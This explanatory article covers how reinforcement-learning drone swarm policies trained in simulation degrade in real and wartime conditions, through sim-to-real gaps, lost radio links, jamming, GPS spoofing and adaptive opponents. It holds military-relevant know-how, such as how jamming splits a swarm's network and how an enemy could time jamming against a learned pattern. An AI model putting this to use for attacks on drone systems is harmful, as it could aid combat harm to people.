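# How drone swarm policies trained in simulation perform in real and wartime conditions

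## How a drone swarm policy is trained in simulation and what changes outside it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate their movements among themselves, so one operator can direct the group without steering each aircraft. Engineers can write the coordination rules by hand or use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. This training usually takes place in a computer simulation because trials with real aircraft are slow and can damage the aircraft. The trained network, called a learned swarm policy, uses a drone's measurements to choose that drone's next action so that several drones work together.

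Training exposes the policy only to the conditions that its designers built into the simulator, and in war it meets others. An enemy may block the radio links with noise (jamming) or transmit false satellite signals (spoofing), the ground may look unlike any of the training maps, and opponents change their tactics once they have seen how the drones operate. Theory, simulation, flight tests and combat each provide some evidence of how much performance then falls, but some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

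### Six drones searching an area

Suppose six small quadrotors (drones with four rotors) have to search a square kilometre of countryside for a stranded vehicle, without a ground station assigning their routes. Each carries a camera, a short-range distance sensor, a satellite navigation receiver and a radio that broadcasts its position several times a second.

At every step, the network on board a drone receives an *observation*: the drone's own speed and tilt, the distances to nearby obstacles, the latest positions of the other five drones, and a record of the ground already covered. It outputs an *action*, which may be a thrust level for each rotor or a velocity for a conventional autopilot to follow. During training, the simulator returns a *reward* after each action, say one point for every new patch of ground covered, minus fifty for a collision and minus a small amount for energy used.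 The *policy* is the rule the network uses to choose an action from an observation. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine this rule, until the policy earns a high reward.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, write the aim as a single quantity to maximize, the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

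Here π is the policy, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over many episodes, each one a complete search from take-off to the time limit. The simulator generates every training episode, so a high J is direct evidence only about simulated searches.

Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEARN*, tested a real system with the same basic setup as the example, although its drones flew to assigned goals and did not search for anything. They flew six 47-gram quadrotors through fields of obstacles, each running a copy of the same policy. Each drone observed its motion relative to a moving goal point, the radioed positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and 32 distance readings. The policy's action was to set four thrust levels. The reward favoured tracking the path accurately, keeping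 a safe distance from obstacles and other drones, and using little effort.

### Training, step by step

The simulator is a program that uses the current state of all the drones and the actions just issued to compute where everything will be a few milliseconds later. Chiu and colleagues used a simulated room of 8 by 8 by 3 metres. At the start of each episode, the program placed pillars in the middle, sometimes a few and sometimes one in each of 24 squares, and set the drones on one side with their goals on the other. When drones collided, they bounced off with a random spin and the episode continued, so the policy could learn to recover from collisions as well as avoid them.

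An untrained network has random weights and cannot keep a drone in the air. Improving it takes a great deal of experience, which the computer gathers by running many copies of the simulation at once. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained a team of drones to catch a fleeing one. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel and completed 10 billion steps in about five and a half hours on one machine. After each batch of experience, a learning algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. Gavin and Bronz, like much drone research, used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small.

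To judge whether an action turned out better than expected, training uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In a team, one drone's observation is a poor basis for that estimate, because the drone may have turned the right way just as another, out of its sight, hit a tree. Designers therefore give the critic information that no drone will have in flight. Gavin and Bronz's critic received the exact position, velocity and orientation of every drone, together with the opponent's actions. The critic in *LEARN* received true distances to the obstacles around each drone, including in directions that the drone's sensors did not cover.

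The critic is used only to train the policy. After training, the designers load only the policy network onto each drone, where it chooses actions based on that drone's own observation. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution. In *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026), each simulated drone has its local observation and its neighbours' messages during execution, but no access to the global state or a central coordinator.

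Some policies are decentralized only in the sense that no central computer picks the actions. In *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026), each drone selects its own action, but it does so from a synchronized list of all active drones and all patients, which has to be kept up to date by radio. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced up to four real drones that got their positions from a motion-capture system, a set of cameras fixed around the track. Neither design would suit the six searchers in a valley without radio or satellite reception.

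The policy's weights usually stay fixed during flight. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue that deployed systems should keep learning wherever they still receive a reward signal. The search team would receive only part of that signal in the field. A drone can measure how much ground it has flown over, but it cannot detect that it flew over the vehicle and missed it, so the most important part of the reward is missing.

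### Why the training happens in simulation

The plainest reason to train in simulation is the number of steps required. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 50 to 100 million steps of PPO to teach a single drone one task, such as hovering, landing or racing. The controller issues 30 commands a second, so 100 million steps would take about 39 days of continuous flight. The longest of these training runs took under two hours in the simulator.

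A policy has to crash to learn what leads to a crash, and outside simulation somebody would have to collect the drone, repair it and set it back at the start each time. The work multiplies with six drones, which can also hit one another. The price of the drones is less of an obstacle, at least for small craft, since the two in *E2E-Fly* cost about $280 and $630. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulation also allows exact repetition. An experimenter can run the same search twice and change only the wind, which is impossible outdoors.

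Simulation steps take little compute, but running many of them does not by itself make an experiment thorough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) reports policies for teams of one to eight drones, each trained for 25 million steps and typically tested on 2,000 episodes per setting. However, it uses only one training run per condition. Its error margins therefore cover random variation between test episodes but not between training runs, which can produce networks that behave differently even with identical settings.

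### The sim-to-real gap as one kind of distribution shift

Aljalbout and colleagues separate the mismatch between the simulated and real environments from the difference in how well a given policy performs in them, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. Here, "sim-to-real gap" refers to the difference in performance. The gap can be small even with a crude simulator if the policy tolerates the mismatch. But a policy may also score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics, then perform poorly on its first real flight.

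A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. The move from simulator to real drones is one such shift, and the change in performance that comes with it is called the sim-to-real gap. Shifts also occur between real flights. For example, the six drones might search a test range well in June and a snow-covered forest badly in January. A good test flight therefore shows that the policy worked under one particular shift. Behdin and colleagues list others that arise after deployment, including ageing hardware, revised goals, and changes caused by the system's own actions.

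The apparent size of the gap between simulation and reality depends on whether a study counts individual drones or whole runs. With eight simulated drones on a straight course, Chiu and colleagues found that 97.5 percent of individual drones reached their goals without a collision, while all eight did so in 88 percent of runs. With 24 drones, the figures were 88.2 and 16 percent. A small drop in the success rate per drone can therefore accompany a much larger drop per run, and studies differ in which rate they report. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking whether policies that score better in simulation also score better in reality. Where that correlation is weak, improvements in simulation do not reliably predict real ones, even if average real performance is high.

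### Five ways in which conditions differ

The first changes are in *vehicle dynamics*, or how the drones themselves fly. Towards the end of the search, battery voltage falls and the motors deliver less thrust than in the simulator, so a drone that brakes at its usual distance from a tree line overshoots. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators rarely model batteries, because voltage depends in a complicated way on load, temperature and age, and that no simplified model fully captures atmospheric turbulence. In a group, the rotors of one drone also push air down onto another. A drone that trains alone never encounters this downwash, so Geles and colleagues put a model of it into their simulator.

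*Sensing and position* can go wrong even when the aircraft flies perfectly. Satellite signals bounce off a cliff, an effect that many simulators leave out, and the third drone computes a position thirty metres east of its true one. It then records a strip of unsearched ground as searched and broadcasts its false position, so the other five drones avoid an empty patch of sky. Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation produce the same kind of error, but an enemy chooses its timing and size.

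Simulated communication is close to perfect, whereas real radio links delay and lose messages. When a drone passes behind a ridge, the other drones' observations still include a slot for its position, which the software has to fill, perhaps with the last value received or a zero. If no message ever went missing in training, the policy won't have learned a useful response to either. Some simulators do include communication limits. For example, *IMAGINE* (2026), on teams that explore an unknown indoor space, limits radio range and data rate in its simulator.

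TIAMAT, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, plans to test a shift in *terrain* by having systems trained indoors or in a desert work in lush forest (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025, *From Abstraction to Reality*). Such a shift can cause problems when an assumption that was harmless in training no longer holds. All the obstacles in *LEARN* reach from floor to ceiling, so Chiu and colleagues kept only the middle row of each sensor's eight-by-eight depth image. If the six searchers used the same input in a wood, a branch just above that row would be missing from the observation, and further training on pillars would not restore it.

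The last kind is the *behaviour of other agents*, including teammates, bystanders and opponents. Suppose the simulator always contained six working drones and a parked vehicle. In the field, one drone crashes after ten minutes, a friendly team crosses the area, and the driver hears the drones and moves the vehicle. Training against an active opponent still builds in assumptions. Gavin and Bronz noticed that their simulated evader had learned to stay close to the arena walls, where the pursuers tended not to follow, so they penalized it to keep the chase in the middle. A real intruder would face no such penalty. Training can also fit a policy to particular teammates. In simulated races, Geles and colleagues found that drones from the same training run avoided each other almost perfectly, but completed only about 60 percent of the race when each flew against copies of itself.

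These five kinds of gap rarely occur alone. A jammer, for example, may block both satellite positioning and the radio link. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that any gap grows in closed loop, when each action affects the next observation. A small position error sends the drone slightly off course, where it receives sensor readings that were absent from training. *Physical AI* also lists a different kind of gap, between what the simulator scores as success and what people want. The search team's reward counts ground covered, so a policy may score well while flying too high for the camera to make out a vehicle. A related failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

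### Measuring the drone and varying the simulator

Designers have two standard ways to reduce the mismatch between simulated and real drones. One is *system identification*, which means measuring the real drone and setting the simulator to match. Sun and colleagues weighed their drones, computed their resistance to rotation from a detailed digital model with an error within 10 percent, and ran the motors on a test stand from zero to full throttle to measure how thrust varies with rotor speed. Then they sent the same sudden command to the real and the simulated drone and compared the responses. Commands took about 90 milliseconds to arrive when the policy ran on a ground computer and under 30 when it ran on board. They warn that the real drone can oscillate or lose control if the simulator leaves out this kind of delay.

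In *domain randomization*, the simulator draws its settings at random for each episode, such as a slightly heavier drone, a noisier sensor or a longer delay. The policy has to work across the whole range, and the designers hope that real conditions fall within it. This is useful for swarms because it doesn't require a precise model of each drone. Chiu and colleagues had no such models for their quadrotors, so they disturbed the dynamics, observations and actions in training and then used the policy on all of them without further adjustment (zero-shot transfer). Randomization makes training take longer. Sun and colleagues report that too much variation slows learning and too little leaves the policy unprepared, and they regard the right balance as an open problem. Because they had measured their drones carefully, they did not randomize the physical properties.

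Both methods cover only what somebody thought to measure or vary, and the form of the variation also matters. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds random errors from a bell curve to each pursuer's own state and to its readings of the others. Such errors tend to cancel over time, whereas a spoofed satellite position is wrong in the same direction for minutes, so a policy that copes with random errors may have no defence against spoofing. Noorani and colleagues also object that domain randomization and related methods assume a small initial gap between simulation and reality, and that even the best simulators do not achieve this. Their paper argues for a new research programme and does not measure how its own approach compares, but the objection fairly describes what randomization assumes.

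### Four layers at which learning can enter

A drone group may contain learned parts without having a learned swarm policy. *Flight control* keeps each aircraft stable and turns commands into rotor speeds. *Target recognition* identifies whether a shape in the camera image is a vehicle, and generally learns from labelled pictures instead of rewards. *Coordination* determines where each drone goes based on what the others are doing. *Mission planning* sets the tasks, their order and when to return. Engineers can use a neural network for any one of these and hand-written rules for the rest. If the six searchers flew fixed parallel lanes and only vehicle recognition were learned, journalists might well call them an AI swarm, but their cooperation would not come from training.

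The published systems work at different layers. *E2E-Fly* covers flight control of single drones, and *IMAGINE* covers coordination. The medical delivery system schedules tasks, which is close to mission planning. Some networks span two layers. The one in *LEARN* both sets rotor thrusts and avoids neighbouring drones, while an ordinary planner supplies the path.

Evidence from one layer is a weak guide to another because the layers depend on different things. A policy that keeps a real quadrotor steady in gusts has dealt with vehicle dynamics but not with a missing teammate. A recognition network that picks out a tank after the operator's link is lost depends on its camera and hardly at all on what the other drones transmit. Coordination depends on all six drones and the radio between them, so a gap between simulation and reality may not be visible in any single aircraft. *Computing on the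 Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on non-military drones, warns that fleet algorithms that work in simulation may oscillate or deadlock with real vehicles. This is expert judgement, with no measured rate. In the search team, such a failure would mean that two drones keep swapping the same strip of ground while the rest of the area goes unsearched, even though each drone passes every test of flight control.

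## What theory predicts when conditions differ from training

The workshop warned about oscillating fleets but gave no rate. Mathematics can quantify such failures, mostly by setting upper limits on how much performance a policy can lose if its simulator is wrong by a given amount. These results apply to both hand-written and learned policies, and they cover a swarm if the "state" includes the position and condition of every drone.

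### How far a wrong simulator can mislead

The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares one fixed policy in the simulator and in reality. The two differ only in their transition probabilities, meaning the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. The size of the difference, e, is the *total variation* distance, which is the largest gap between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. Suppose a drone in a gust has a 3 percent chance of drifting into the trees in the simulator and a 4 percent chance in reality. If no other event's probability differs by more, e is 0.01.

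The value of a policy is its expected discounted return. If every reward lies between 0 and R and the discount factor is γ, this value is at most R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ).

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove the lemma by tracking the difference in value between the two worlds step by step. If both worlds start in the same state, the policy chooses actions in the same way and collects the same reward, so no difference arises until the drone moves to different next states. To isolate the effect of that one disagreement, they apply the simulator's physics to every later step. The future value then lies between 0 and R/(1−γ), and the worlds disagree about at most a share e of the probability, so the disagreement changes the value by at most e·R/(1−γ). Because the next state is one step away, discounting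 multiplies this bound by γ.

What remains is the same comparison one step later, starting from wherever the real world has sent the drone. It adds the same cost again, discounted once more, and so on without end. Summing 1 + γ + γ² + … multiplies the one-step cost by 1/(1−γ), which gives the lemma:

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γ·e·R / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how much future reward an error can affect, and the other reflects the number of steps at which an error can occur. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the loss from a single step is at most 0.99 × 0.01 × 100R = 0.99R. Summing over steps multiplies this by 100, giving a bound of 99R when the maximum value is 100R. So the bound allows an error of one percentage point per step to remove almost all the value. At e = 0.02 the bound is 198R, which exceeds the maximum possible loss.

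Some of this pessimism comes from the method of proof. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that the usual proof counts a new error of 1 percent of the total probability at every step, so after 100 steps the simulator has misplaced all of it. But each new error can only come out of the probability that the simulator and reality still share, which after 100 steps is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If the simulator's rewards are accurate, the corrected bound is R/(1−γ) − R/(1−γ(1−e)), or about 49.75R in the example.

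No smaller bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Applied to drones, the simulated drone hovers safely forever and earns R at each step, while the real one has a 1 percent chance per step of crashing and earning nothing more. The value drops from 100R in simulation to about 50R in reality. They also show that the trained policy can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the bound, or 99.5R here.

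Real losses are often far smaller than this bound, because the derivation assumed that every bit of misplaced probability turns the best possible future into a worthless one. A gust that puts a drone twenty centimetres from its simulated position usually leaves it in a state about as good, and the next few commands correct the offset. Errors in states that the policy never reaches don't count, since Dann and colleagues average the error over the states it visits in the real world. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) likewise derives bounds from average model errors, where earlier work had used maximum errors.

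Total variation also exaggerates small displacements. If both worlds are deterministic but place the drone one millimetre apart, they have no outcome in common, so e is 1. Some other bounds therefore measure physical distance and assume that nearby states have similar values. Fan and Ramadge object that this assumption fails at the edge of stability, where a slight push makes a robot fall over. A drone flying through a wood often faces a similar problem, because a shift of a few centimetres can turn a near miss into a crash.

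Policies learn to exploit the simulator's errors during training, so they tend to lose more performance outside the simulator than its average accuracy would suggest. Dann and colleagues note that a simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, which the policy then learns to visit repeatedly.

In their experiments, a standard physics program stood in for reality, and policies trained in a learned copy of it. Policies trained in copies fitted the ordinary way failed on three of four simple control tasks. When they gathered data where the copy's errors were largest, the policies came close to the best possible result on all four. In a separate measurement on a simulated pendulum, the second approach had a larger average prediction error than the ordinary one (0.076 against 0.055), but less than half the error in the regions where small changes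 mattered most (0.081 against 0.178). A drone simulator's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well policies trained in it will perform.

Wartime conditions can differ from the simulator much more than these examples do. If the simulated radio links never fail, losing every link has probability zero in training, but it may be almost certain near an active jammer. Then e approaches 1, and the bound allows any drop in performance. The lemma is informative about small mismatches, such as slight errors in the simulated drag or motor delay. It also assumes that the policy observes the true state, so false GPS positions need a separate bound.

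### How errors compound over a flight

Suppose a drone has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious error at each step. Its chance of completing 500 steps without one is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. At the 30 commands a second used in *E2E-Fly*, 500 steps take about 17 seconds. For the same chance over a ten-minute flight, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 36,000 steps. If six drones err independently at the original 0.1 percent rate, the chance that all of them fly for 17 seconds without a serious error is about 5 percent.

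This calculation assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step, regardless of earlier errors. In flight, one error makes the next more likely because it puts the drone in states that were rare or absent in training.

The standard theorem on performance outside training conditions concerns imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because it makes roughly Tε errors and each can affect up to T remaining steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 500, this upper bound is 250.

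How quickly the drone recovers from an error matters more here than how often errors occur. Over those 500 steps, a drone that corrects each error immediately spends an average of half a step in an error state, compared with about 107 steps for one that never recovers from its first error.

Small errors can carry a learned controller into situations its training data doesn't cover, as happened with a real drone flying among trees. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a single quadrotor, not a swarm, to steer from camera images by copying a human pilot. The pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was less precise and ended up heading straight for trees, closer than the pilot had ever been, where it needed hard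 turns that the recordings didn't contain. The team then let the drone fly itself while the pilot supplied the correct commands for the situations it got into, and retrained it on all the data. After three rounds of training, the pilot no longer had to intervene in an indoor arena with plastic trees.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that this kind of practice reduces the extra penalty to at most uTε, where u is the largest penalty one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to recover, the limit falls from 250 to 2.5. However, ε is here the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, so if jamming or new terrain changes those states, ε is no longer known. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm in its setting can avoid quadratic growth, because a learner has no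 information about states it never visited.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator has an advantage over one trained by copying, because it learns from the consequences of its own actions, such as the collisions in *LEARN*. But its training can only include recovery from situations that the simulator can produce.

When a policy learns only from recordings of an expert, its errors can grow faster than quadratically with the number of steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for controls that vary continuously, such as thrust, the growth can be exponential if the policy is smooth and has no built-in randomness. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. The problem largely disappears if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.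 In a simulated system they built to be difficult, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

One remedy is to have the policy commit to several actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, committing to four or eight actions reduced the drift. However, a drone that does this cannot react to a branch or an interceptor until the sequence ends.

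### When an opponent chooses the conditions

Unlike wind, an enemy looks for a policy's weak points. The simulation lemma weights each error by how often the policy encounters it, and an enemy can make those encounters more frequent. It might jam the radios only when the drones bunch together to cross a ridge, or lure them into terrain where they have performed badly before. Average performance in ordinary conditions then matters less than the worst result the enemy can cause.

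Game theorists measure this weakness as *exploitability*, which is the result that perfect play would secure minus the result that a strategy gets against an opponent who knows it and makes the best possible reply. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play secures an average of zero, so a strategy's exploitability is the most that an opponent can win from it per round, on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose an opponent plays rock 60 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 20 percent each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it gains an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round. Rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.4. A learner that trains against this opponent long enough will always play paper. If the opponent then switches to scissors, the learner loses every round. "Always paper" has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, although it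 was the best strategy against the training opponent.

Choosing each move a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero but wins nothing from the opponent who favours rock. A player can compromise by playing paper in half the rounds and a random move in the rest, which gains 0.2 a round from the original opponent and loses at most 0.5 a round to a new one. Designers of swarm policies face the same trade-off between performance against the enemy they expect and protection against others.

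A swarm might, for example, train against jammers that transmit for twenty seconds and pause for ten. A high-scoring policy would learn to have the drones share their positions by radio during the pauses. An enemy who notices this pattern can then jam the pauses, and the drones have no other way to coordinate. A human would change tactics after a few losses, but a policy with fixed weights adapts only if it has some memory of recent events and its training included opponents who change tactics.

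Exploitability is again a worst case. The enemy has to discover the weakness, usually without access to the network, and needs the equipment to exploit it. Designers can also prepare for bad cases with methods such as minimax regret training, which minimizes a policy's largest shortfall from the best achievable result.

### When many drones fail together

One argument for using a swarm is that a mission can survive the loss of a few drones. How much protection this gives depends on whether the drones fail independently. In a swarm of 20 drones, each with a 10 percent chance of failing on a mission, the chance that a majority (11 or more) fail is about 7 in 10 million if the failures are independent. If one common trigger causes all the failures, either every drone fails or none does, so that chance rises to 10 percent.

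Intermediate cases are closer to the second figure than one might expect. Suppose a common trigger disables the whole swarm in only 1 percent of missions, and independent failures account for the rest of each drone's 10 percent failure rate.

| Cause of failure | Average number of drones that fail | Missions in which a majority fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 2 of 20 | about 0.7 in a million |
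| Common trigger in 1% of missions, otherwise independent failures | 2 of 20 | about 1 in 100 |
| Common trigger only | 2 of 20 | 1 in 10 |

Every row has the same average number of failures, so the failure rate per drone cannot distinguish them. A mission with twenty drones also tests the shared trigger only once, so rare triggers are easy to miss.

A swarm whose drones all carry the same network is vulnerable to this kind of shared failure. If the network chooses its actions without randomness, identical observations produce identical actions. A spoofed satellite signal that shifts every drone's estimated position in the same direction can push them all off course together. In practice the drones observe different things from different places, so their failures will rarely coincide completely. Giving them different networks should reduce the overlap further, but networks trained in the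 same simulator still share that simulator's omissions. If none of them encountered a spoofed signal in training, using different networks offers little protection against one.

### What domain randomization can guarantee

Domain randomization is a common defence against all of these problems. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) treats the randomized simulator as a set of possible worlds. In this model, ideal training produces the policy with the highest *average* value over those worlds, weighted by how often training samples each one. Actual training may fall short of this.

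A policy with a high average score can still do very poorly in one condition. Suppose 5 percent of training episodes contain jamming. Policy A scores 100 in clear conditions and 0 under jamming, while policy B scores 90 in both. A's average is 95, so randomized training favours A, even though A is useless on a front where jamming is constant. B has the higher average only if more than 10 percent of episodes contain jamming. Which policy training favours therefore depends on a percentage the designers chose, perhaps without much thought about this effect.

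Chen and colleagues prove that good average performance can carry over to the real world under three conditions. The real world must be one of the sampled worlds. The policy must have a memory, so that it can identify which world it is in during the mission, for example by inferring from a sluggish response that the drone is heavy. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other within a limited expected number of steps. For a finite set of worlds, the total shortfall from the best policy for the real world then grows roughly with the square root of the mission's length. A mission 100 times as long has a shortfall only about ten times as large, so the average loss per step shrinks.

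Drones violate the last requirement whenever they crash. In Chen and colleagues' counterexample, the policy must make an irreversible choice before it can learn anything about its world. For example, a drone might have to enter one of ten valleys, only one of which is safe. If it cannot tell them apart from outside or turn back once inside, training in all ten possible worlds cannot help, and it loses the entire mission nine times out of ten.

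Rare conditions can also have no influence on the policy even when training includes them. Chen and colleagues construct a case that, for a mission of 500 steps, has 2,005 possible worlds and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives less than 0.25 in 2,004 of the worlds and 1 in the remaining world. Trying the second action once loses at least 0.25 in nearly every world, while the chance of being in the exceptional world adds only about 0.12 on average. The policy with the highest average reward therefore never tries it, and if the real world is the exceptional one, that policy earns 250 out of a possible 500. This happens even with ideal training and a real world that is in the training set. The guarantee does not apply to a condition that the simulator cannot represent at all.

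Behdin and colleagues make the broader objection that randomization assumes designers can close the gap between simulation and reality before deployment. Recorded data from the real system can help designers choose better settings. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) prove in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* that, with enough recordings, a range of settings fitted to the data narrows towards the true ones. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the simulator can represent the true settings and that the recordings are sufficient to identify them. This approach suits properties such as a drone's mass or drag, which change little between flights. It could do harm for jamming, because recordings from a test range with little or no jamming would concentrate the training on those conditions.

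## Simulation experiments on jamming, lost links and false GPS positions

Recordings from a quiet test range contain little jamming, so researchers usually add it to the simulator. They delete some of the messages between drones, or falsify some of the drones' observed positions, and count how often the mission still succeeds. These experiments are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but their results depend heavily on how the simulator represents the attack.

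### What jamming does to a learned team

Jamming rarely cuts all the radio links between drones at once. A receiver can decode a message if its signal is strong enough relative to the noise, and both the signal and the jamming weaken with distance.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks*, use a simple model in which signal strength falls with the square of the distance. Their drones transmit at up to 0.25 watts and their jammers at 0.5 watts. If a link works whenever the teammate's signal arrives at least as strong as the jammer's, a drone 100 metres from the jammer can receive signals from teammates up to 71 metres away, while a drone 40 metres from it can receive them only from within 28 metres. If these two drones are 60 metres apart, the outer one can receive the inner one's signals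 but can't get its own through.

A jammer therefore breaks the team's network into fragments, which change as the drones move. Among the six searchers, two drones near a jammer might receive no messages while the other four keep exchanging positions. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, notes that a swarm can also split when it loses a drone that relays messages for the rest. Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, warn that one broken link can cause failures that spread through the whole network. They give this as a reason for studying four simulated drones but do not measure how often it happens.

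A broken link changes what the policy observes. In *AC-MASAC*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated leader and up to five followers to fly in formation. A follower's own observation consists of seven numbers, four for its own position, speed and heading and three for the leader's position and speed. The leader flies at 10 to 20 metres a second. If the link fails and the software repeats the last values received, the leader will have flown 50 to 100 metres from its recorded position after five seconds. Followers earn their formation reward only within 50 metres of the leader, but a follower acting on the old position would keep formation with a point the leader has already left.

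Filling the gap with zeros can do more damage than keeping the old values. If an entry gives a teammate's position relative to the drone, zero puts the teammate in the same spot as the drone, and a policy that has learned to avoid collisions may swerve needlessly. If the entry is a map coordinate, zero moves the teammate to the corner or centre of the map. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) tested a simulated swarm that had to cover an area while its links failed at random, and concluded that an all-zero message "actively misleads the swarm".

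That study added a second network that predicts each missing message from earlier ones. The researchers trained the policy with 30 percent of links failing. With the predictor, the drones covered between 90.9 and 92.6 percent of the area at every failure rate tested, averaged over ten runs. Predictions got worse when they removed the stored history of messages. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) tested its own prediction method on five tasks and found that it helped most when losses were high.

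Prediction works as long as the silent drone keeps behaving as drones did in training. In war, a drone may have gone silent because it was shot down. The predictor would then still count it as part of the formation, and the other drones would leave its share of the ground unsearched.

### How success changes as messages go missing

Designers can also prepare the policy itself for lost messages by deleting messages at random during training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) credits this method, message dropout, to Kim and colleagues. Message dropout is domain randomization applied to radio communication, so it covers only the patterns of loss that the designers chose.

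Most experiments use independent losses, in which each message has the same chance of going missing whether or not the previous one arrived. Liu and colleagues ran their main tests with perfect links in a flat airspace of 700 by 600 metres. In an additional test, each update from a given teammate went missing with a fixed probability. They report that coordination held up at losses of 10 to 20 percent, and that at higher losses formations became less precise but did not break up completely, and no drones collided with each other. They describe these results only in words, without success rates, so the decline can't be compared with that of another policy. They credit this resilience to the network's attention mechanism, which weighs information from different teammates, but their comparison with a version lacking attention assumed perfect links.

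Even a measured success rate at 20 percent independent loss would be weak evidence of performance under jamming, because random losses at that rate resemble a poor radio link, where a new update nearly always arrives within moments. The simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At 20 percent loss, the chance that five particular updates in a row are all lost is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and the leader moves at most 10 metres in that half second. If a jammer blocks the link for ten seconds, the leader can move 100 to 200 metres.

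*EgoSwarm* (2026), which trains robot teams partly on recordings of people working together, has the same limitation. Its average success rate fell from 72.2 to 66.7 percent when the researchers dropped 30 percent of messages, each independently of the others, and added a delay of a tenth of a second. The success rate was 53.3 percent on the worst affected of the three tasks.

*UC-PSRO* (2026) reports how often simulated swarms reached an objective against an opposing team at different levels of message loss. The best learned policy, which was trained with message dropout, succeeded in 35 percent of missions when every message arrived and in 62 percent when three quarters were lost. A policy trained without dropout succeeded in 23 to 35 percent of missions across all levels of loss. A hand-written controller that was given the objective's location and always steered towards it succeeded almost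 every time, although it lost more drones.

The policy does better with fewer messages, so it is making poor use of the ones it gets, and the rising curve should not be read as resistance to jamming. Its 35 percent result with perfect radio is also weak. Training may have ended with heavy message loss and left the policy best suited to those conditions, but that is a guess. The hand-written controller succeeded because it had the one piece of information the mission depended on and did not need to receive it by radio.

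*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested how lost messages affect a policy trained with every message arriving. At each step, an agent plans a short sequence of actions and refines it when messages come in, so it still has a plan to follow if they stop. Across 50 runs with four agents at each loss rate, the success rate fell smoothly as more messages were lost. In an example with 95 percent of messages missing, only one agent completed the task.

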